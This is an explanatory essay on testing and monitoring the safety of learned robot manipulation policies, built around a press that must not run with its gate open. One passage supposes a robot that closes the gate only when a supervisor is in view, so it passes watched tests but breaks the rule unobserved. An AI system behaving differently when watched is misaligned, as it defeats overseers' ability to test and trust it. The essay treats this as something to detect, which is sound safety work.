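To check a rule automatically, engineers have to state it in terms that a computer can evaluate at every moment. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, expresses "the press never runs while the gate is open" as

□ ¬(*running* ∧ *open*)

The box means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Sensors on the press and the gate determine whether *running* and *open* are true at each step. In the *SafeManip* (2026) simulations by Huang, Huynh and colleagues, a step lasts a twentieth of a second, so a nine-second press cycle would have 180 steps.

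Software converts the formula into a monitor with two states, "kept" and "broken". The monitor starts in "kept" and switches to "broken" at the first step when the press is running and the gate is open. In the simplest version it then stays in "broken", so a run with one stroke made while the gate is open gets the same result as a run with eighty. Huang and colleagues add a recovery condition that resets the monitor. For the press, this condition could be the gate closing, and the monitor could then count the breaches and time each one.

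Other rules concern the order of events. Within one cycle, "don't start the press until the gate has closed" becomes

¬*start* W *closed*

W stands for "weak until". The left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or for the whole cycle if that never happens. With an ordinary "until", a robot that never touched the press would break the rule, because the gate would never have closed. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak version for household rules such as closing a jar before lifting it.

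A true-or-false verdict treats a gate that is 6 mm short of closing like one that is wide open. Fan and colleagues therefore use signal temporal logic, which also gives the margin by which a run kept or broke a rule. If the press may run with a gap of at most 5 mm, the margin is the smallest value of

5 − *gap*(*t*)

over all the moments *t* when the press is running. A 6 mm gap gives −1, and a 200 mm gap gives −195. To compare breaches of different rules, Fan and colleagues choose a severe level for each rule and measure how far towards it the breach went, up to a maximum of 1. For contact force the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 500 newtons scores 1.

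Automatic checks agree well with people, at least in simulation. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, asked reviewers to judge videos of 240 runs without seeing the software's verdicts. The reviewers also marked about 96% of the violations that the software reported, and the software found about 99% of the violations that the reviewers marked. But a simulator gives the software exact positions and forces. The sensor on a real gate can get dirty or be taped over, and Huang and colleagues point out that anyone deploying the monitor would have to measure how much such errors affect it.

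### What a single safety score leaves out

A robot can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. Before any training on *ManiGuard*'s tasks, three policies appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in many of those runs the robot never touched a relevant object. In the runs where it did, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A fair score for the press would therefore divide the number of strokes made with the gate open by the total number of strokes. Huang and colleagues do this for every rule, dividing violations by the number of times the rule applied.

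A clumsy robot can also look cautious. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether robots approached a hazardous action, reached the point just before harm, and completed the action. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA finished in 34% of runs and one called VLA-Adapter in 36%. But NORA reached the point just before harm in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter, so its slightly lower completion rate doesn't mean it was safer. At the press, engineers should count every attempt to start a stroke with the gate open, even if the blank falls out or a safety filter blocks the command.

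Near misses also matter. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a warning zone around each safety limit and measures how long the robot spends inside the zone or past the limit. In one run, the robot lifted a pot but spent about 62% of the time in a warning zone or past a limit. A robot that closes the gate a twentieth of a second before every stroke obeys the rule, but a slightly stiff hinge would make it fail.

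*SafeStage* groups hazards by whether the robot has to deal with them before, during or after moving the target object. In one task, a bottle is resting on a coffee can that has to go onto a plate, so the robot should move the bottle first. With ordinary instructions, about 71% of successful runs broke the task's safety condition. The figure is that high partly because Luo and colleagues built each of the 97 tasks around a hazard, so it doesn't describe ordinary work. The robots did worst when they had to make something safe before starting, a step similar to closing a gate before a stroke. About 87% of their successes on those tasks were unsafe.

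Telling the robot to be careful doesn't help much. When Luo and colleagues described the specific hazard in the instruction, the share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. Huang and colleagues gave one policy a long list of safety rules. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, but the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. Adding "and close the gate" to the instruction at the press might therefore disrupt the robot's work without making it much safer.

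Evidence is mixed on whether more capable robots are safer. Lyu and colleagues found that 12.5% of the successful runs of their best main policy were unsafe, compared with 37.5% for the weakest. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on tabletop tasks but no clear relationship in kitchens. Five kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested under the same conditions had success rates from 43% to 82%, but their shares of safe runs were all between 49% and 52%. Greater skill probably prevents safety violations caused by clumsiness, but there is no obvious reason it would stop a robot from skilfully taking an unsafe shortcut.

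### Finding out whether the breaches came from people

These results don't show that the robots learned their violations from people, and some suggest other causes. Huang and colleagues ran the same monitor on policies and on human demonstrations from the training collections. In the kitchens, people broke 0.73% of the rules that applied and the policies broke 6.6%. On the tabletop, the figures were 0.10% and 0.8%. The policies broke rules eight or nine times as often as the people, so they probably didn't copy most of their violations from human habits. The people were steering robots in a simulator, though, and got no bonus for working faster.

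Peng and colleagues kept only demonstrations that finished the task and passed the monitor they later used to test the robots. After training on these, four policies still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the runs in which they touched something relevant. The new demonstrations contained no breaches to copy, but the policies' earlier training data may have contained some.

Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm only on safe demonstrations. In tests, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of matching hazardous ones, such as throwing away valuables. It repeated the useful movements it had learned even where they did harm. When its training also included examples of refusing hazardous tasks, it completed only 0.4% of them.

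A developer at the press can start by running the same rule check on the recordings and on the robot. If the gate is open in 80% of the recorded strokes and about 80% of the robot's, the robot may well have copied the workers. If it is open in 1% of the recorded strokes and 9% of the robot's, most of the robot's breaches probably have another cause. Similar rates could still be a coincidence, because a gripper that keeps slipping off the handle would also leave the gate open. To help distinguish copying from coincidence, the developer can also check whether the robot leaves the gate open in the same situations as the workers did.

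Retraining gives stronger evidence. The developer removes the suspect demonstrations, perhaps using influence functions to choose them, and trains a new robot. A second new robot, trained with the same number of demonstrations removed at random, serves as a control, since having less data can also change behaviour. Suppose the original robot breaks the rule in 24 of 200 test runs, the control in 23, and the robot trained without the suspect demonstrations in 5. Those demonstrations then probably caused most of the original robot's rule-breaking.

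Each version of a robot's policy needs several training runs because results vary by chance. Fan and colleagues trained the policy π0.5 on pairs of successful attempts that began in the same position, one safe and one unsafe, to make it favour the safe one. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, but one run reached 94.5%. Reporting only that run would have overstated the gain as 9.5 percentage points instead of 5.8.

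If the breaches continue after the suspect recordings are removed, the robot may still have learned them from people. Many robots start from a model that someone else trained on thousands of hours of other recordings. Removing one factory's footage from the last stage of training doesn't remove a habit the model learned earlier.

### Changing one cue at a time

A robot can learn both how and when to break a rule. If the workers hurried and left the gate open more often when a timer on the wall showed that their shift was nearly over, the robot might leave it open more often when it sees a timer, even though it has no shift to finish.

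A paired test can detect this. Engineers run the robot twice from the same starting position, with the same blanks, lighting and instruction, and change only the timer. Some of the benchmarks use a similar design. Chen and colleagues match each hazardous scene with safe ones that need the same movements, and Peng and colleagues change only the target's colour, the wording, the objects' positions or the room while keeping the safety rule fixed. At the press, the engineers should also try a blank display of the same size to check whether any bright rectangle on the wall confuses the robot.

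Testing the effect of a supervisor is particularly important. A robot trained on workers like those at Bernstein's phone factory, who switched to the official procedures when they saw a manager's hat, could learn to close the gate when it sees that hat. It might then do well in every ordinary safety test, because tests tend to have people watching, but leave the gate open on the night shift. Some test runs should have nobody in view.

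People ought to take more care when somebody is walking past. If the robot closes the gate more often then, it may have learned some real caution from the workers. It still breaks the rule the rest of the time, though, and it can't respond to someone outside the camera's view. Engineers can use a dummy for this test, as Chen and colleagues did when they replaced a baby with a soft mannequin. Engineers should also make sure that the press can't run with the gate open, and count each attempt to start it that way as a breach.

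These tests show what the robot's behaviour depends on, but not where the dependence came from. To find that out, the developer can check whether the workers in the recordings also left the gate open more often when the timer was visible. If they didn't, the timer may be affecting the robot's vision in some other way.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the robot leaves the gate open in 24 of 200 runs with the timer visible and in 6 of 200 without it. The rates are 12% and 3%, a difference of 9 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

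√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) = 0.026

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 4 to 14 points. The timer therefore almost certainly has an effect, but it could be fairly small or very large.

Matching the runs in pairs can narrow the interval. Suppose the robot breaks the rule only with the timer in 20 pairs, only without it in 2, and both times in 4. The totals are still 24 and 6, but the interval shrinks to about 5 to 13 points, because the engineers can disregard the pairs in which the timer made no difference.

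Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%, the engineers would need about 1,500 independent runs with the timer and 1,500 without. They should also decide in advance which cues to test. If they test 20 cues that have no effect, they should expect about one to appear significant at the usual 5% level.

A test without any breaches is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true breach rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean runs in a row is

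(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the robot left the gate open in 1% of cycles, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 4.9%. So 300 clean runs allow the engineers to rule out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 300 parts an hour, a 1% rate means three open-gate strokes every hour. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out rates above about 3/*n*. To show that the robot leaves the gate open less than once in 10,000 cycles, the engineers would need 30,000 clean runs, or 100 hours of work.

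Even that calculation is valid only if the test cycles resemble the ones the robot will face later. A hundred hours of testing with flat blanks provides very little evidence of how the robot will handle crooked ones.

### Comparing the robot's reward with the intended one

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks to set up. If the robot has an explicit reward function, for instance from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), engineers can also compare that function with one that describes what the deployer wants. They can't do this for a policy trained by direct copying, because it has no explicit reward function.

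Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores some of the differences. It first adjusts each reward function *R*:

*C*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[*γR*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

Here *s*, *a* and *s*′ are a state, an action and the next state, *γ* is the discount factor, and E is an average over randomly drawn states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A*. The adjustment cancels potential shaping (points that the robot gains and later loses). EPIC then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

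√((1 − *ρ*)/2)

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

Two reward functions can be a small distance apart and still differ on what matters most at the press. Suppose both give 10 points for a sound part, but the deployer's subtracts half a point for an open gate and the robot's adds half a point. In a sample where half the parts are sound and half the gates are open, independently of each other, the correlation is 0.995 and the EPIC distance is only 0.05. Yet if the part comes out sound either way, the deployer's reward function favours closing the gate every time and the robot's favours leaving it open every time. The small distance is still correct, because the deployer's reward function subtracts only half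 a point per cycle for an open gate instead of treating a closed gate as a constraint.

A large distance can be misleading too. At this press, where one open stroke in 100,000 causes an injury, a penalty of 1 point per open stroke ranks all policies exactly as a penalty of 100,000 points per injury does. But if half of the sampled strokes have the gate open, the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is about 0.71, the same as for unrelated reward functions. That might be a useful warning if the robot will move to a more dangerous press, but it is a false alarm if the robot stays at this one.

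Later work tries to account for how the environment behaves. EPIC randomly combines states, including some that can't follow each other, and a learned reward function may give those combinations meaningless values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the environment to concentrate on more realistic transitions. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) introduces distances that put upper and lower bounds on how badly a robot could do in the worst case by following the wrong reward function. These distances treat the two injury penalties as identical at the original press.

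All these methods need a correct reward function for comparison. A deployer who could write a complete one would hardly need the robot to learn the aim from workers, so the comparison is most useful for checking one part of the job that the deployer can describe well, such as the gate.

### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short set of questions that would show whether a robot's aims match a person's. They compare these questions to a driving test. A robot passes if, from every state, its behaviour would score within a chosen tolerance of the best possible score under the person's reward function.

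The exact version of the test assumes the robot plans perfectly and its reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as seconds saved and open-gate strokes. Each of the person's preferred choices then puts a limit on the robot's weights. Many of these limits are redundant, so the examiner can drop them and ask only about the rest. Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that under some conditions a fixed number of questions is enough for an unlimited number of environments.

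At the press, the examiner could have the robot's planner choose between a nine-second cycle with the gate open and a 12-second cycle with it closed. If the planner chooses the closed gate, it values keeping the gate closed at more than three seconds of work. It might still open the gate if the deployer later doubles the reward for speed, so the examiner should also test savings of 30 seconds or ten minutes. Even if the planner keeps the gate closed in every test, a larger saving might change its choice. To establish that keeping the gate closed is a constraint, an engineer has to look at how the planner works.

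The test becomes much less certain when the examiner can only watch the robot. Brown, Schneider and colleagues tried approximate versions of it in grid worlds and a simulated driving task, including tests that concentrate on states where the choice of action matters most. A robot can pass such a test with the wrong aim, because a different aim may lead to the same actions in every state tested. The result also depends on the examiner's values, so a production manager might fail the robot for closing the gate.

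### Monitoring the robot at work

Once the robot is working, the deployer can run the same gate monitor on every stroke. The log should include the gate's position, each start command, and each command the interlock blocked. It should also record the software version and any changes nearby, such as a new timer or a different feeder for the blanks.

If the press makes even one stroke with the gate open, it should be stopped. The interlock is there to make that impossible, so the urgent task is to find out why it failed. Retraining the robot wouldn't repair the interlock.

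Blocked start commands are less urgent, but they show what the robot would do without the interlock. Suppose that in testing the robot tried to start the press with the gate open in 3% of cycles. At 300 cycles an hour, the interlock should block about nine attempts an hour, with a standard deviation of about three. Eighteen or more in one hour would happen by chance about once in 200 hours, so that is a reasonable threshold for investigating. A smaller rise that lasts all week can be just as significant, so the deployer should look at longer periods too.

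The deployer should also repeat the relevant tests whenever the robot's surroundings change, without waiting for a breach. If the factory installs a timer above the press, a paired test will show whether the robot responds to it. After any extra training on local footage, the deployer should run the full set of tests, because a few hours of recordings could teach the robot a new shortcut.

Retraining makes sense when the investigation finds that the robot has learned the wrong behaviour or has never seen the right one. If the robot keeps pressing the start button after the interlock blocks it, somebody should demonstrate going back to close the gate. If the handle has worn smooth and the gripper slips, replacing the handle is a better solution than retraining. Before engineers use the robot's logs as training data, they should run the monitor over them and remove or correct the breaches,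 including attempts the interlock blocked.

The new version has to pass the old tests and a test for the fault that prompted the retraining. Some of the test runs should be new, because engineers who keep adjusting a robot until it passes the same 300 runs will eventually have one that does well on those runs but not necessarily on others. The previous version's clean record doesn't count for the new version, since retraining may have changed how the robot handles the gate.
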